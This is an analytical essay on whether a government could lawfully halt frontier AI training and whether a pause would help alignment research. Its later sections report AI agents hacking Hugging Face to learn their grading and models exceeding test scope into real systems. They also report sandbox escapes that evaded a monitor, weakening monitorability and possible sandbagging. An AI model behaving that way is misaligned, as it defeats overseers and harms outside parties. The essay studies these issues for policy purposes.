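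Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, reads the Act much more narrowly and thinks that even Biden's reporting rule went beyond it. Mehra argues that Congress meant the Act for shortages of tangible goods with a direct link to national defence, not for speculative future threats. On that view, a halt over existential risk would be an especially bad fit. Even on a broader view, the president can use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

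A president might try to stop frontier training indirectly, by giving defence contracts priority at the largest data centres so that too little capacity was left for it. This would be closer to how agencies normally use the Act. But the government would need real defence work for all that capacity, and money from Congress to pay for it.

The Act is still in force, but only until 11 December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended it as part of a stopgap funding bill, which became law in early September according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The government was still using the Act in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III money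 for oil refineries. A two-year order that relied on the Act would outlast it unless Congress renewed the Act again.

Congress usually renews the Act but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again for several weeks in late 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend it by five years. Renewal might bring tighter limits. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would cap control of civilian distribution at one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. Even with the extension, that is too short for a two-year halt.

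A few provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). One of them, 50 U.S.C. § 4558, covers voluntary agreements. It could help developers who wanted to pause together, but it could not force anyone to join them.

### How courts would review a halt

People who think a federal agency has acted arbitrarily or skipped required steps normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of that law, so a challenger has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. The exemption makes a real export control hard to overturn. It would give less protection to a domestic training ban that Commerce had merely labelled an export control, because the challenger would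 mainly argue that Commerce had no power to impose such a ban.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, challenged the June directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful. A government can avoid review if its order is short enough, but a two-year ban would give the courts plenty of time to rule.

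Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon gives a better idea of how judges might react. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked enforcement of Trump's directive while the case went on (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*). In August, she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the measures were unlawful retaliation (MLex, *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules*, 2026). She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but called its evidence "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

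The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during an active military conflict. On 25 September it denied Anthropic's petitions (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The panel was split, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

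In April the appeals court weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A general training ban would cost the whole industry far more, and it would restrict what companies may build, whereas the April case concerned what the Pentagon buys. Both differences would probably make judges less deferential. A president would have a better chance with detailed evidence of danger from the government's own technical experts, but that evidence wouldn't make up for the lack of a statute authorizing the ban.

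### What Executive Order 14409 does not authorise

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump asked developers for time to assess frontier models before release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. A developer can refuse the assessment without breaking the order, and no agency can use the order to keep a model off the market or stop a training run.

This doesn't prevent a halt under some other law. Powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department remain in force even if the president doesn't mention them, and the department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic. The president could also replace the order with a stricter one at any time. But for now, the administration's formal policy is that cooperation before release is voluntary, and anyone challenging a sudden ban would cite that policy.

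### Powers in Europe and China

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and can fine providers that don't comply. These powers concern the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model's release, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. In China, the rules on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public, but the government has never depended on narrow statutory powers to stop a company. In 2020, regulators halted an enormous share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese halt to AI development would depend much more on the leadership's wishes than on the courts, and the leadership could end it just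 as abruptly.

### What developers do when an order may not last

Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a Defense Production Act order would comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Longer court fights vary widely in length. Truman's seizure lasted less than two months, while Trump's emergency tariffs stayed in force for about a year, despite lower-court rulings against them. A developer's lawyers would probably advise it to plan for a halt of a few weeks to a year, whatever length the president had announced.

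Even if the courts upheld an order to pause, a new president might revoke it, or the president who issued it might change course. The record of federal AI policy is short, but it already includes two quick reversals. The Commerce Department began collecting reports under Biden's AI order by the end of January 2024, and Trump revoked the order less than a year later. Commerce rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule after about four months, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

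A developer that expects to resume training in three months will continue research below the threshold, and has little reason to move good researchers to alignment projects that need two years. Doubt about whether a halt will last therefore also makes people less likely to use the time well. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance that the halt would hold and a 50% chance that people would then use it well, which gave an average benefit of just under 9 percentage points. If legal doubt cut those chances to 20% and 25%, the average benefit would fall to less than 2 points, and a fairly small added danger would outweigh it.

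The first court victory might also lift the halt only for the company that won it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the power of federal judges to block a policy for people who have not sued. The developer most eager to resume could sue first and, if it won, start training while its competitors were still under the halt. A more cautious developer, even one that had welcomed the halt, would then have to choose between suing and falling behind.

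A legally weak order could still be useful if it only had to last a few weeks. If a test revealed a clear and immediate danger, most developers might comply without suing, and Congress could use the time to decide whether to pass a law. But a president who ordered a two-year pause on the same authority would give every developer a reason to sue immediately.

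## Would a halt violate freedom of speech?

A limit on training compute probably would not violate freedom of speech, but a ban on publishing AI research probably would. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A halt could conflict with it by restricting how much compute developers use, whether they release model weights, whether users can get a model's answers, or what researchers publish. The free speech objection is weakest for the first of these restrictions and grows stronger with each one, because running chips is mostly a physical activity, while publishing a paper is plainly speech.

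*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat such restrictions. Scher favours restricting AI and co-wrote the argument about extinction described earlier, so the legal obstacles that Mark and Scher concede should be taken seriously.

The test a court applies depends on how closely a rule targets what people say. A rule that singles out a topic or viewpoint normally has to pass strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule aimed at conduct usually faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial link to an important interest. In 1968, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had reasons for protecting draft cards that were unrelated to his message.

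### Compute and weights

A cap on compute resembles the ban on destroying draft cards because it restricts what developers do with chips, regardless of what text their models later produce. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important government interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe would probably qualify too.

A developer's best reply would be to cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The tax singled out the press, and an exemption meant that a few large newspapers paid most of it. Compute is arguably as necessary to a language model as paper and ink are to a newspaper, and a high compute threshold would also affect only a few large companies. The government could answer that it chose the threshold because of danger, not because of the content of the models' output. That answer would be more convincing if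 the cap covered every large training run, including those for weather or biology models.

Model weights are a harder case because courts already treat some software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal judge ruled in his favour in 1996. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that source code can be speech, since programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. The panel did not extend this to object code, the compiled form that computers run. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the panel's ruling never became binding.

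In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine publisher from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

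Training algorithms look a lot like Snuffle. People write them in readable code, discuss them, and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way, and Mark and Scher think a court would probably treat them like object code. The counterargument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court can't easily separate what the weights do from what they express. Some researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is fairly close to what Bernstein was doing.

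The government might win even if a court accepted that weights are speech. Since Bernstein's case, courts have let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software and restrict computer files for making untraceable guns. Export law itself gives developers some protection by exempting software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as one of the ways export rules incorporate First Amendment values.

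A flat ban would be harder to defend on free speech grounds than a licensing system. When the government requires a licence for speech, courts expect clear criteria, quick decisions, access to judges, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A licensing agency for model releases could meet those conditions, but a two-year moratorium gives developers no licence to apply for. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium comes close to the kind of censorship that courts almost never allow.

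### Access to a model's answers

Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a language model speech rights. They expect courts to protect people who use one to write, much as the law protects people who spend money to spread a political message. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any.

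An American who loses access to a model could make a similar argument. But the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, partly because no person intends what a model writes. The lawsuit over the June suspension ended before a court ruled on the question.

A halt can mostly avoid this problem by stopping new training and leaving existing models on sale. The problem would return if the government allowed new models only after safety tests. A test for bioweapon instructions examines text, so a judge might decide that the test restricts speech on a particular topic and apply strict scrutiny.

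The government's best precedent would then be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such support, without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that the ruling would help defend tests for biological weapons, but that some judges might find loss of control too abstract.

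No court has decided whether publishing weights or training a model is speech, or whether a safety test counts as a restriction on a model's answers. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software in general is speech.

### Why research has the strongest protection

An order that forbids speech before it takes place is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government can sometimes punish people for publishing something harmful, but it has to meet a much higher standard to stop them in advance.

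The leading case on national security is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam, and the Supreme Court ruled that it had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a restraint. The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The ruling shows that classification alone doesn't justify an order against a publisher.

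The government did win such an order in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone outside government. The trial judge blocked publication because he thought wrongly silencing a magazine was less terrible than helping to cause a nuclear war. People who want to restrict AI research over existential risk would make the same comparison.

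The precedent is weak, however. It is one trial judge's decision and binds no other court. While an appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The judge also relied on a law Congress had written for nuclear secrets, and nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs work. A president who ordered AI researchers not to publish would have no comparable law to rely on and would have to prove a danger that many experts dispute.

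### A ban on publishing cheaper training methods

Suppose the government caps training runs at 10^25 operations, and researchers then publish a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. A developer can now train a model within the cap that used to take 10^26 operations. The government can lower the cap, but after a few such discoveries it would have to inspect chips that universities and small companies own. A ban on publishing the methods would slow this down.

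The defenders' best argument is that a government can switch off a data centre but can't make thousands of engineers forget a published technique. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Secrecy about nuclear science may have mattered in 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues held back several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If one unpublished result could obstruct a weapons programme, withholding a few important training methods might make a compute cap last years longer. But the physicists withheld their papers voluntarily, so no court had to approve the secrecy.

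Critics reply that much of ordinary machine learning research involves making training cheaper, so a ban would reach far beyond a few dangerous papers. Cheaper methods also let university researchers run safety experiments that only companies could otherwise afford. The companies with the best methods already keep many of them private, and a ban on publication would let them keep using those methods while everyone else fell further behind.

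The critics' strongest point is that making it a crime to publish training methods gives officials control over the main evidence that their own policy isn't working. A researcher who thinks the cap is too high needs to show that a dangerous model can be trained below it, and the most convincing proof is the method itself. Morland later made a similar complaint about nuclear secrecy. He thought it had removed from free debate the only public policy that had ever put the nation's survival at risk.

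In court, the defenders could satisfy only part of Stewart's test. The damage might well be irreparable, but it would be much harder to call direct or immediate, because someone would first have to read the paper, obtain chips, train a model and lose control of it. *Holder* would help the defenders only a little, since the ban in that case covered work done for or with listed terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. A paper published for anyone to read is closer to independent speech. Mark and Scher consider research classification sound policy, but they find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

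So the defenders are probably right that a compute cap would weaken without limits on research, but a publication ban issued by executive order would almost certainly lose in court. A government has better options. It could cap the compute used in experiments, which regulates conduct rather than speech, although that would miss methods that people discover on paper or with small models. It could also ask researchers to hold results back, as Szilard did. Congress could go further and ban the publication of a few especially dangerous methods, while still letting researchers announce that the cap was failing. Other scientists couldn't check such an announcement without the details, so the law would need to give some of them access, and even then it might not survive in court.

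### Could officials use a halt to punish a company for its views?

A halt could also violate the First Amendment if officials used it to punish a company for what it had said. The best available evidence on this danger is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in late 2025 when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of the Claude models and Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

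On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, saying he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" as he announced the federal ban on its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The four-page memo justifying the designation was dated 2 March.

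The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, which led to cases in two courts.

| | Trial court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Evidence of a security risk | Too thin | "Ample support" |
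| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. The first question was easy to answer, since Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, finding that the private talks had stayed respectful and that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

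The appeals court in Washington saw the refusal itself as a legitimate reason for the blacklisting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military technology controlling its lawful uses.

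That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to cut off Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military, or why the official memo discussed the company's behaviour in the press. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, although the appeals court ruled under a different law.

The accepted risk is worrying as a basis for a halt because it is so general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But in San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. An official with the power to stop unsafe models could call every frontier model a black box, then choose a target for some other reason. Anthropic could prove retaliation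 because Trump and Hegseth insulted it online and Michael put his complaint in writing, but a more careful official would leave much less evidence.

Courts might be stricter about a halt than about a purchasing decision, and Lin thought that even the measures against Anthropic went beyond the government's role as a customer. The Washington ruling may also be overturned. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

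The evidence is mixed on whether the punishment silenced anyone. In April the Washington judges found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled" during the case (MeriTalk), and the company has kept talking. Smaller companies and individual employees have less protection. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. This matters for existential risk because governments depend on developers to tell them what their models can't safely do, and Anthropic was punished partly for saying so in public.

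A halt that applied one published threshold to every developer would be harder to abuse than a power to stop models one at a time. Officials could still favour some developers when granting exemptions or deciding who could restart first, so those decisions would need written criteria and prompt court review.

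## Would a pause give alignment research useful time?

A pause would probably give alignment research useful time, as long as researchers could keep using the strongest existing models. They would still have plenty to study if only new training runs were halted. But a halt that also cut off access to existing models, as the June 2026 suspension briefly did with two of them, would stop much of the research it was supposed to give time to.

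### The argument from time

A clear recent version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, though he was writing only for himself. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making each new level of AI capability safe takes time.
2. If nobody restrains development, the next level may arrive before researchers finish that work.
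3. A system that arrives too early could kill or disempower humanity.
4. So development must sometimes wait.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second is a forecast, and it could be wrong if alignment turns out to be easy or if AI progress slows down anyway. The third is the worry about existential risk, which both sides of this debate share. Carlsmith complains that some opponents of restraint admit that scenarios where these premises hold are realistic, yet offer no plan for surviving them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who rules out a pause in all circumstances. But the argument also depends on an unstated premise, that researchers would get useful work done during a pause.

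Carlsmith distinguishes three factors that determine whether people can develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A pause directly provides only restraint. It reduces risk if safety progress continues in the meantime and risk evaluation is good enough for a government to judge when to start and end the pause. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had plenty of power to restrain development but very little ability to evaluate risk. It could shut a model down within hours but could not say what would count as a fix.

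Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Delay also has downsides, since people keep dying of other causes and civilisation stays exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith calculates that another year is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of those downsides one counts. This threshold is low, but he assumes a perfectly enforced pause with no side effects. The threshold is also a reason not to keep a pause in place until someone can prove that AI is safe, because progress might become too slow to meet it long before then.

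### Belrose's feedback objection

Engineers almost never get a complicated system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. Nora Belrose, the AI researcher who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, argued that alignment research works the same way. She said a pause would disrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

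The obvious reply in 2023 was that users could easily jailbreak GPT-4. Belrose answered that this confuses alignment with robustness, since an aligned model can be tricked just as a sincerely helpful human assistant can. Belrose even thought that too much training against manipulation could do harm by leading a model to treat its users as enemies.

Belrose also argued that a pause would return alignment researchers to the conditions they worked under before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when they had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading centre for this theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. Belrose thought the period might have done more harm than good, because theories that nobody could test became orthodoxy and misled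 researchers and the public.

Belrose considered alignment and capability research almost inseparable, since training on human feedback made models both better behaved and much more useful, so a government could hardly freeze one without the other. If it tried, it would probably make researchers get approval for safety experiments that might also improve capabilities, which would slow safety research further.

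These arguments drew on an optimistic view of how much time alignment needs. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, and Belrose expected it to remove a secret plan against humans, because such a plan would not help the model score well. Someone who believes this has much less reason to want extra time.

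The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no strong model, whereas researchers during a pause would still have the best existing ones. OpenAI also used human feedback to train models of the GPT-3 generation, so one of the field's main successes did not depend on GPT-4.

Even if research runs at half speed during a pause, researchers still end up with more finished work than they would have without one. To show that a pause would do harm, Belrose must therefore rely on either the claim about misleading theories or some separate drawback, such as a jump in capabilities afterwards.

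### What researchers learned from new and old models

Events since 2023 support Belrose's point that some problems only became visible in strong models. GPT-4 could not have caused anything like the most prominent incident of 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

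The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate says little about ordinary use. Still, if the pause that the 2023 open letter requested had lasted until now, nobody would have seen this behaviour. (Nobody would have been hacked, either.)

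Records from older models also contained evidence that no one had examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems that they had mistaken for part of a simulation. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with outside evaluators. By then the company had released stronger models. This is a good argument for slowing down, because the evidence had been in Anthropic's own logs for about seven months.

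Some alignment research doesn't require the most capable models. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, by then no longer OpenAI's strongest model, to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, small enough for a university to study easily.

It is harder to know how far such results apply to later models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models to argue that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

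AISI's work suggests that researchers with only older models could foresee that AI systems would become harder to oversee, but would need the newest models to learn how quickly. In May 2026, AISI published a study based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts, which identified more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems (summarised in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI then tracked the relevant properties in new models as it tested them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

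### Is oversight keeping up?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. In May, AISI judged that existing methods largely worked for systems at the time, but that newer methods were not mature enough to replace them if they failed.

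By December, monitoring had become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved, and that the ability to track what agents do therefore matters more than ever. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch a plan that the model never writes down, and models can now solve harder problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among previously tested models was on problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

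AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes refusals, and the model refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused about equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six runs of that sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with safeguards off.

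Outside checks on developers also have limits. METR, an independent group that assesses risks from frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. A government deciding when to end a pause would need evaluators with more access and independence than METR had in this review.

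An earlier METR review shows that evaluators rely on experience with released models. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Belrose could cite this as an example of feedback from real use. Evaluators would still get such feedback during a pause that stopped training but left existing products on sale, though not during one like the June suspension.

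*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) finds that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Safeguards have also improved. The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. By Belrose's distinction, however, better safeguards are progress in robustness, not in alignment.

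Overall, the evidence makes the second premise of the argument from time more plausible than it was in 2023. Safety research is advancing, but new models are undermining some of the methods it relies on. Belrose's objection overlooks a way that a pause would help with this. If developers stopped releasing stronger models, researchers could improve a monitor while the models it watches stayed the same, and the feedback loop might work better for a while.

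Risk evaluation is less developed than either side needs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If a pause were to end only when researchers had shown that the next model was safe, there would currently be no agreed test for ending it. Developing that test would be among the most useful things to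 do during a pause.

Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. This is the closest thing so far to a real alignment pause. It shows that two leading developers thought extra time would help, but not how much it did.

### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research means having AI systems do some or all of alignment research, such as proposing experiments, writing and running code, and checking the results. Carlsmith considers it very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow.

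Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much AI can help and why people still have to check its work. After finding the fourth case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. But an earlier, smaller scan, which also relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, missed the batch containing the January case.

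A halt might forbid the strongest models, which are the ones that would speed up alignment research most. These models are also good at making AI more capable, because both kinds of research involve training models, running experiments and reading the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. A government worried about AI building better AI would want to restrict such models. Doing so would slow alignment research to something closer to human speed, but if the government left them available, a company could continue capability research and call it safety work.

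Inspectors would find it hard to tell the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive access to private data to try to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain. To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version.

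A second problem is that a misaligned model could deliberately do slightly worse work on many safety tasks, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic thinks its precautions would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe, but AISI's results suggest that such precautions are getting harder to maintain. The value of a pause therefore depends on when it starts, because stronger models are more useful for research but harder to trust. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which was far too weak to run research projects. If a pause starts too late, researchers may have very capable models whose work they can't rely on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only the interests of people alive today, favours a delay of at most a few years, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

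Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would avoid the dilemma by using the time to increase human intelligence first and having the smarter humans solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods of increasing intelligence to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers could eventually give faster results, but he thinks the technology is a long way off, and developing it quickly would require a lot of help from AI.

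Carlsmith thinks a halt should explicitly provide for automated alignment research, with enough chips and access to sufficiently capable models. This rules out some otherwise attractive designs. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies spend all their compute on outside customers would leave the companies' own alignment teams with none, unless it included an exemption. Under its nine-month rule for models used in AI research, alignment researchers in December 2026 would be limited to models such as Opus 4.6.

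An exemption for "alignment research" would be hard to enforce because, as Belrose argues, alignment and capability work are nearly inseparable. It would probably be easier to forbid new training runs above a threshold and let researchers use existing models however they like. Some capability research would continue, but inspectors would check chips and training runs, which is much simpler than judging a researcher's intentions.

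### How productive would a pause have to be?

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the argument works. Suppose that alignment needs six more years of work at the present pace, and that dangerous systems are three years away. Without a pause, researchers finish half of the work. Now suppose that a government adds a four-year pause and that the three years of normal development remain. Researchers still do three years' worth of work outside the pause, so they have to do the other three during it:

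**3 + (4 × pace) ≥ 6**

The pause is therefore long enough only if research during it runs at 75% of the present pace or more.

That pace could easily change if funding rose or fell, researchers left, or those who stayed lost access to strong models. The table below gives a figure for each factor, where 1.0 means no change from today. Multiplying the three figures gives the pace.

| Invented case | Funding | Staff | Model access | Pace in the pause | Years of work done (6 needed) |
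|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 77% | 6.1 |
| Funding falls by a fifth | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 61% | 5.4 |
| A quarter of staff leave | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 64% | 5.6 |
| Researchers lose the best models | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 4.8 |
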